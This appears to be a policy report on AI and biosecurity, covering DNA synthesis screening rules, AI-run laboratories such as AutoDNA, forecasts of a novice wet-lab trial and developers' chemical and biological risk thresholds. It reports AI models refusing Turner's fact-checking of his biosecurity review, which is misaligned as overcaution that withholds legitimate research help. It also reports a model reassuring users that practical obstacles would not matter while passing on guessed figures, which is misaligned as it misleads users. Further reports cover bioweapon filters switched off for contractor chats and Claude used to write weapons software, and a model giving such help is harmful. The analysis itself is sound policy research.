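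The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. These requirements take effect in stages, and the policy will be fully in force in October 2027.

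The largest change from 2024 is that suppliers will no longer vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, described in CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of suppliers that comply. NIST will also run mock attacks on screeners and suppliers to see what they catch. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies.

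An offender can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole institution, so colleagues and administrators have a reason to pay attention to what someone is ordering. A separate US policy from July 2026 applies similar pressure to high-risk experiments. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes National Institutes of Health director Jay Bhattacharya, who wrote that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for evaluating and reporting such work.

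The screening policy binds only buyers who take federal money. NTI notes that the text encourages screening of all orders but gives no one the means to enforce it. A later administration can rewrite the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on the agency's funding.

Congress could remove both limits with a law. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in January, would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue binding regulations. NTI wants its sponsors to merge it with a House bill and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

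Support for a law is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in safeguards that other companies operate, so the signatures of American DNA manufacturers, which would have to do the screening, are better evidence that the proposal is workable. Manufacturers that already screen also stand to gain from a law, because they now compete with firms that avoid the expense.

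### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Commission has included gene synthesis screening in a biotechnology bill, as the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) noted in January. A Commission bill becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. The UK government's screening guidance, published in October 2024, asked suppliers and users of synthetic DNA to follow common standards but did not require them to.

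More recent British spending has gone to other defences. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an organisation with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments. This work limits the damage from a dangerous project but does little to stop anyone from getting materials.

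American rules may spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers who want to sell in the United States would have a commercial reason to meet its requirements. This incentive would be strongest for companies with many American customers. She also lists obstacles, including the limits of US jurisdiction, deadlock in Congress and the risk that the industry will capture its regulator.

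Screening coverage is therefore incomplete, and people outside the field should not expect a public map of the gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Published policies would leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers would let an order through. Legitimate customers would still be able to get genetic material cheaply and with little trouble. This last condition matters for the survival of screening, because scientists who find it a constant nuisance will lobby against it.

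### Licences for hazardous chemicals

Chemical controls are older and more often legally binding. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires nearly every government to pass laws against chemical weapons, declare certain chemical plants and admit international inspectors. It binds people and companies only through those national laws.

Some of those laws, and others aimed at home-made explosives, apply to retail sales. A 2019 EU regulation bars the public from buying or possessing certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives, although member states may license some of them at limited strengths. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. In Great Britain, the Poisons Act 1972 requires private individuals to hold a Home Office licence for listed explosive ingredients and poisons, and requires businesses to report suspicious purchases, significant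 losses and thefts.

A chemical licence covers a named substance, so a shop assistant can look it up. DNA is harder to control that way because one company may receive orders for a great many different sequences, most of which nobody has ordered before. Somebody has to judge each sequence, and the list of dangerous ones needs constant revision. Chemical sellers, by contrast, have to judge the buyer, because many hazardous chemicals are ordinary industrial goods and the seller can learn little from the substance alone.

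| Measure | Whom it addresses | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US health department guidance on DNA screening | Suppliers, customers and makers of benchtop machines | Advice |
| US national policy of November 2026 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding and, through them, their suppliers | Condition of funding, fully in force from October 2027 |
| US Senate bill of January 2026 | The Commerce Department, which would write rules for the industry | None unless enacted |
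| Screening rules in the EU biotechnology bill | The synthetic DNA trade in the EU | None until adopted |
| UK screening guidance of 2024 | Suppliers and users in the UK | Voluntary |
| EU regulation on explosives ingredients | The public and sellers | Binding |
| UK Poisons Act | The public and sellers | Binding |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Governments | Binding on states that have joined |

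### Aum Shinrikyo

Some groups do obtain what they need. In the early 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own premises, and members with university training in chemistry and biology. It tried to make biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its nerve agent killed more than 20 people, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but only after many accidents and failed attempts. The group never produced the agent on the scale its leaders wanted.

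In a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security, Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues found that Aum's strict hierarchy made its weapons programmes easy to start and fund but distorted the work and the leaders' assessment of it. They drew partly on interviews with imprisoned members. The biodefence scholar Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also blames much of the biological programme's failure on how Aum was organised, because secrecy and divided responsibilities kept people from learning from one another.

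Money, premises and qualified staff were not enough for the work to succeed, and a novice with an agent would usually have none of the three. But Aum is poor evidence that such projects always fail, because the group persisted and its easier programme eventually killed people. Danzig and colleagues warn against being reassured by repeated failures, since a determined group needs to succeed only once.

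Aum's scientists could not consult outside specialists without risking exposure. An agent might also ease that difficulty, since a downloaded model can be consulted in private. But no model could have made the sect's leaders welcome bad news or made them put the most competent people in charge.

The case also shows that controls can come late. Japan did not pass a law specifically against making and possessing sarin, the nerve agent Aum used, until April 1995, a month after the subway attack.

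### A laboratory run by AI agents

If machines can do the bench work, a person's lack of practical skill matters less, whichever side is right about tacit knowledge. The most advanced public example is AutoDNA, which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. A user asks for an experiment in ordinary language, and several AI agents search the literature, plan the procedure, check which ingredients are in stock, write the control code and run the instruments. If the result falls short, they propose a change and try again.

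Jiang Qingling (江庆龄, 2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, reports that the main demonstration stored a digital message in DNA and read it back correctly, taking 11,382 hardware operations in total. If a single unrepaired failure would have ruined the run, the equipment and code would have needed a failure rate below about one in 16,400 operations for a 50% chance of finishing. But many of the operations repeat the same few movements, so the count is better evidence of the machine's reliability than of the plan's difficulty.

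An earlier version of the paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports a run that stored one 46-character sentence in DNA. The run involved 25 instruments and 9,365 hardware steps, and took 162.9 hours, nearly a week. People intervened only to replenish the ingredients. The system spread the sentence over 78 DNA strands of eight letters each, whereas genes typically have hundreds or thousands of letters.

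Other tests in Wu and colleagues bear more directly on whether the agents could replace an expert's judgement. In a routine test for particular genetic sequences, AutoDNA identified the same samples as positive as a person did by hand. While writing the code for that test, an agent noticed that it had left out a liquid transfer, which would have left the instruments processing empty containers, and corrected the mistake. In another test, the agents improved DNA synthesis over several rounds, raising the yield of each step from 93% to about 98%, close to the best result people had reported. They then tried to save time, but the yield fell and they stopped. Even at 97.7% per step, only about 83% of eight-letter strands were complete, because errors compound across steps, as they do in software.

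Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes what people still did for the version of the system in *Nature*. They built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents (the chemical ingredients), restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The experiments involved only DNA and RNA, without cells or animals. Turner points out that human expertise still supports the system even when the person requesting an experiment has none. The paper did not test whether novices could use the system to do dangerous work, or how much it would help them.

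With AutoDNA, people who have access to the laboratory need less skill to get an experiment done. Someone without access gains very little, because building a copy would take the equipment and expertise that AutoDNA lets its users do without. As long as such laboratories remain expensive, each will have an owner who can ask what an experiment is for.

Laboratory automation is still uneven. R&D World describes AutoLabs, a US national laboratory's agent system for chemistry experiments. The agents loaded correct instructions for four of five test experiments, but the physical robot could fully carry out only two of the five, so writing the instructions was easier than carrying them out.

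A run may also finish but produce the wrong thing. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, reported dozens of new materials in 2023 and later had to correct its paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. In biology, *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination, mixed-up samples and gradual drift as persistent problems. A technician who works with the equipment every day may notice some of these, but a remote user who receives only a file of results probably won't.

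### Remote laboratories and their customers

A user does not need to own an automated laboratory to benefit from one. Contract research organisations carry out experiments for a fee, and cloud laboratories let customers control equipment through software. An agent would interact with a cloud laboratory much as it does with any other online service, sending instructions and receiving data.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, researchers from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design rounds of experiments, which a cloud laboratory then ran, to make a protein more cheaply without using living cells. The system cut the cost per gram by 40% compared with the best previous result and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27%. Specialists from both companies had set up the project, so the laboratory was willing and the results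 don't show what an unknown customer could persuade a laboratory to do.

Checks on those customers are at an earlier stage than checks on DNA orders, but the two overlap. Under the 2024 US framework, cloud laboratories and contract research organisations counted as DNA suppliers if they made and distributed synthetic DNA as a service, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). The 2026 policy that replaced it requires certified suppliers to verify their customers.

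Several proposals would extend controls beyond the sale of DNA. In a commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou recommends screening proposed experiments before an automated laboratory runs them. He distinguishes this from operational safety, such as AutoDNA's practice of testing its code in a simulation first. A simulation can catch an instruction to measure an empty container, but it can't show whether anyone should do the experiment. Turner would add controls on who gets access and records of who authorised the work. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, told *Nature* that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

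A laboratory that runs experiments for customers can in principle check more than a DNA company can, because a request for an experiment shows how the customer wants to use the material as well as what it is. The laboratory also keeps the samples, sees the results as they arrive and can stop at any stage. Automation would then concentrate work once done in many private rooms at businesses that keep records and could be harmed if their services were misused.

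Screening experiments is harder than checking DNA sequences against a list, because the reviewer needs to know the field and the customer. An automated laboratory also loses much of its speed if it waits for a specialist to approve each experiment. Like DNA suppliers, laboratories that compete on speed and price therefore have a reason to check less. A laboratory could use an AI model as a first reviewer and refer doubtful requests to a person. Turner wants tests of the complete system to find out whether such screening catches prohibited experiments before they run.

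### How long supply controls can hold

Many people who work on biosecurity see materials as the best place to intervene. Monrad and colleagues call synthetic DNA an outstanding "biotech governance chokepoint". One reason is that a supplier's checks apply whichever model the customer has used. Governments can tighten these checks after a model's release, but they cannot tighten restrictions on the model itself. Someone who downloads a model in December 2026 will still be able to run it in October 2027, but will then face suppliers under stricter rules than today's.

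Physical work is also slow and leaves traces such as delivery records, rent payments and witnesses. Nobody can start thousands of laboratory projects the way hackers start thousands of attacks on websites, because each project needs its own materials and workspace.

These safeguards depend on people continuing to make the checks. Suppliers have little reason to turn away a paying customer if nobody enforces the law, and rules tied to research grants do not cover all customers. The American record suggests that governments act slowly. A quarter of a century will separate the poliovirus synthesis of 2002 from full enforcement of the 2026 policy, which even then will cover only federally funded buyers. Over the same period, synthesis technology has moved from specialist companies to machines that fit on a laboratory bench, so regulators had to extend their rules to those machines. They may next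 need to extend them to automated laboratories.

The two views disagree less than they appear to. The first concerns what better models can do by themselves, and it seems right because a more capable model still cannot produce physical materials on its own. The second concerns what happens to the checks, and the evidence supports it too. Better models may also make suppliers' mistakes more dangerous, even if those mistakes become no more common. Such mistakes seldom mattered while most people lacked the skill to use dangerous materials, but agents and automated laboratories could supply more of that skill.

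That is an argument for starting to extend the rules before the other barriers weaken, given how long the last extension took, and against relying on supply controls alone. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats synthesis screening and laboratory regulation as parts of prevention and has separate chapters on detecting an outbreak, tracing its source and responding to it.

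## What forecasters and AI developers expect

Estimates of the risk that an unskilled person with an AI agent could carry out a biological attack depend on expert judgement. The Active Site trial was a rare chance to check that judgement, because people could forecast the result before seeing it.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

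| Median forecast | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts came between the other two groups.

The forecasts for novices with AI were more clearly wrong than the one for novices with the internet alone. The internet-only forecast of 12% may have been reasonable, because at that true rate a group of 76 would have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. But if the true rate with AI had been 27%, a group of 77 would almost never have had only four successes. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance of so few successes would have been below 1%.

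The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do a task routinely forget how much a beginner has to learn. However, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and a group that tends to forecast low will look skilled whenever the result is low. One trial therefore can't establish that superforecasters are better judges of these barriers.

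Survey respondents also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The 15 respondents who had best forecast the laboratory trial with novices gave a median only somewhat lower, at 0.18%.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest change makes sense, because the question includes laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people, which don't depend on what novices can do. The forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus from start to finish by a larger amount.

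The forecasters also estimated the outbreak risk for different possible results of a repeat trial with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. It was 1.3% if half succeeded with AI, and 0.3% if only 5% did. A tenfold rise in completion thus raised their estimate of the risk only about fourfold, presumably because they expected other barriers to remain.

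The forecasters did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast for novices with AI was 7% if the study were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. This narrow range shows agreement more than accuracy, because the forecasters had seen each other's earlier answers, and chance alone could easily move the result for a group of 77 by three percentage points.

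The new forecasts could be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes behind the trial's unworkable DNA plans. Parry and colleagues note that AI models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. Forecasters have overestimated what novices would achieve with a model and underestimated how quickly models would improve. Until someone tests a barrier, expert judgement is weak evidence of whether it will hold, and that evidence gets weaker as newer models replace the ones the experts considered.

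### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI developers can't run an eight-week laboratory trial before every release, so several of them define thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance and commit to stronger protections once a model might have reached one. Anthropic has two of these thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do | Anthropic's judgement |
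|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (CB-1) | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it |
| Higher (CB-2) | Well-resourced teams without a world-leading specialist | Develop and use new weapons of this kind | Not reached by Opus 5.5 or Claude Mythos 5.2 |

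Neither threshold describes a complete beginner. Someone with a science degree may still be a novice at the task, but has some basis for following instructions and asking questions.

Anthropic can treat a model as having reached the lower threshold without having found that it has. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a slightly earlier model, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to be fully confident either way, so it assumes the model has reached the threshold. The protections include automatic filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model's weights. The company believes they make the catastrophic risk low but not negligible.

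But the filters were switched off for contractor chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### The remaining barriers in the system cards

A model would cross the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not do this because it had few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and a poor sense of how reliable its technical claims were, and it made mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports no improvement on several of these weaknesses.

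The last weakness is also a barrier for beginners who delegate coding. In Anthropic's tests, people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some figures were guesses. The model also reassured users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, then readily revised its plans when someone objected, but a novice may never object.

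Other tests suggest that the gap between specialists and other scientists is narrowing. In one exercise, Anthropic had five biologists with doctorates plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease, working with experts in using language models. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from them, and the best team of generalists outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Specialists were still better at noticing small technical problems. The exercise covered only a defensive plan on paper, and none of the biologists was a novice.

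Anthropic's judgements about the higher threshold have also become harder to make. When it released Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the decision much less clear than for previous models and thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a planning exercise for Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic still found what it called "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing loosely relevant research.

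Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold. He objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed its mind, and he doubts that the method would catch a sudden advance before it happened. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, reaches a similar conclusion. It notes that the decision depended heavily on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemistry. Two considered it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero, so a different third rater could have changed the overall impression.

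Whether a model meets a threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version of the higher threshold concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The current version requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up a capable team without replacing its best scientist might seem to meet the old description and not the new one.

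### OpenAI and the International AI Safety Report

OpenAI uses a similar pair of levels. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so its lower level concerns much the same people as Anthropic's. The "Critical" level covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Unlike Anthropic's higher threshold, it also covers a model that can use connected tools and equipment, such as an automated laboratory, to complete the whole process without human intervention.

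*How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that by April 2025 OpenAI had concluded its models were approaching the High level. OpenAI applied that level to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and to GPT-5 in August. It said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was acting as a precaution. The two companies made the same decision with the same reservation. Their agreement is weaker evidence of dangerous capability than two independent findings would be, because both assumed a capability they could not rule out.

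The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is similarly cautious. It notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Leading models also matched or exceeded experts on tests of relevant knowledge. But Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to judge how much physical and practical barriers still hold people back. Their report came out in early February 2026, shortly before the results of the Active Site trial, so they could not use the best evidence on that question.

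### Novices or people with some training

Some people who work on biosecurity think researchers should study people with some training instead of novices. People with training know what to ask and can recognise many bad answers, so they can benefit from a better model sooner. On this view, the danger would have been growing for years before a novice first succeeded, and a developer that waited for that success would already have released several dangerous models. Past attacks support the argument. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

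Written tests give mixed evidence on whether experts or novices gain more from AI. In a January 2024 study of GPT-4, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer questions about creating a biological threat. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates scored 64% on a planning task with Claude Mythos Preview and 37% with the internet alone. Their gain of 27 percentage points was larger than the roughly 12 points gained by the novices that Zhang and colleagues tested on computer-based biology. But the novices gained more proportionally, since their accuracy more than tripled while the biologists' scores less than doubled. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison can't show which group benefits more.

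Records of misuse more clearly support a focus on trained people. In its 2026 review, Anthropic describes four groups that used Claude to develop software for conventional weapons, all for equipment they already had and understood. One group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, which a novice would not have had. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to help work out why. In biology, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development.

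Anthropic has changed its protections accordingly. Its safeguards on models from 2025 were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic expresses concern about sophisticated users who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and about states with weapons programmes. It therefore launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Organisations doing biomedical research can now apply for Mythos, a less restricted version of the latest model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

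Those who favour studying novices reply that there are far more of them than experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 with a doctorate in biology, a 1,500-fold difference. The number of novices hardly matters if they have almost no chance of success. But if each has more than a one in 1,500 chance, novices as a group would be expected to succeed more often than the biologists, even if every biologist with that intent were certain to succeed.

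These numbers are only illustrative. The calculation assumes that biologists are as likely as anyone else to want to cause mass harm and that everyone who wants to would try. It also counts all successes equally, though a trained attacker might do more damage. Still, it shows why an improvement in novices' abilities could matter a great deal even if it were too small for the Active Site trial to detect.

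Studies of trained people would give an earlier warning, while studies of novices would show when the number of capable people was about to grow sharply. No published trial has measured how much AI helps people who already have experience with laboratory work. Such people vary so much that two random groups might differ considerably before the trial began. One proposed solution is to have each person do one task with the internet and a similar task with AI, with half of them using AI first, so that researchers can compare each person's results with and without AI.

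### From test scores to real risk

Even a well-designed test doesn't establish how likely harm is. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers, covering tests of models, trials with people, DNA screening and developers' safety policies. It focuses on what biosecurity tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Safeguards also hindered Turner's own work. When he asked AI agents to check his facts, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, and he finished the job by hand.

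The results for Mythos 5.1 show the gap that Turner describes. The model scored 58% on a virology test that includes images, compared with an average of 22% for experts. Yet expert reviewers found serious errors in its advice, and none rated the model as highly as a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also plans to drop one of its automated biology tests, partly because a good score may be weak evidence that the resulting design would work. SecureBio, which helped create the virology test, has called the connection between such scores and real-world risk an open question.

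Trials with people come closer to measuring real-world risk because they include the user's mistakes. Teran, writing for NTI, considers them far more informative than standard benchmarks. But they still leave out how many people would try, whether they could get materials and whether anyone would stop them. The forecasting study is one of the few attempts to estimate how AI's benefit in the laboratory would affect the risk of a major outbreak. The median forecast was that a fivefold benefit would go with about twice the risk. That ratio is a judgement by people who had misjudged the trial and whose initial estimates of the risk differed by a factor of 200 or more.
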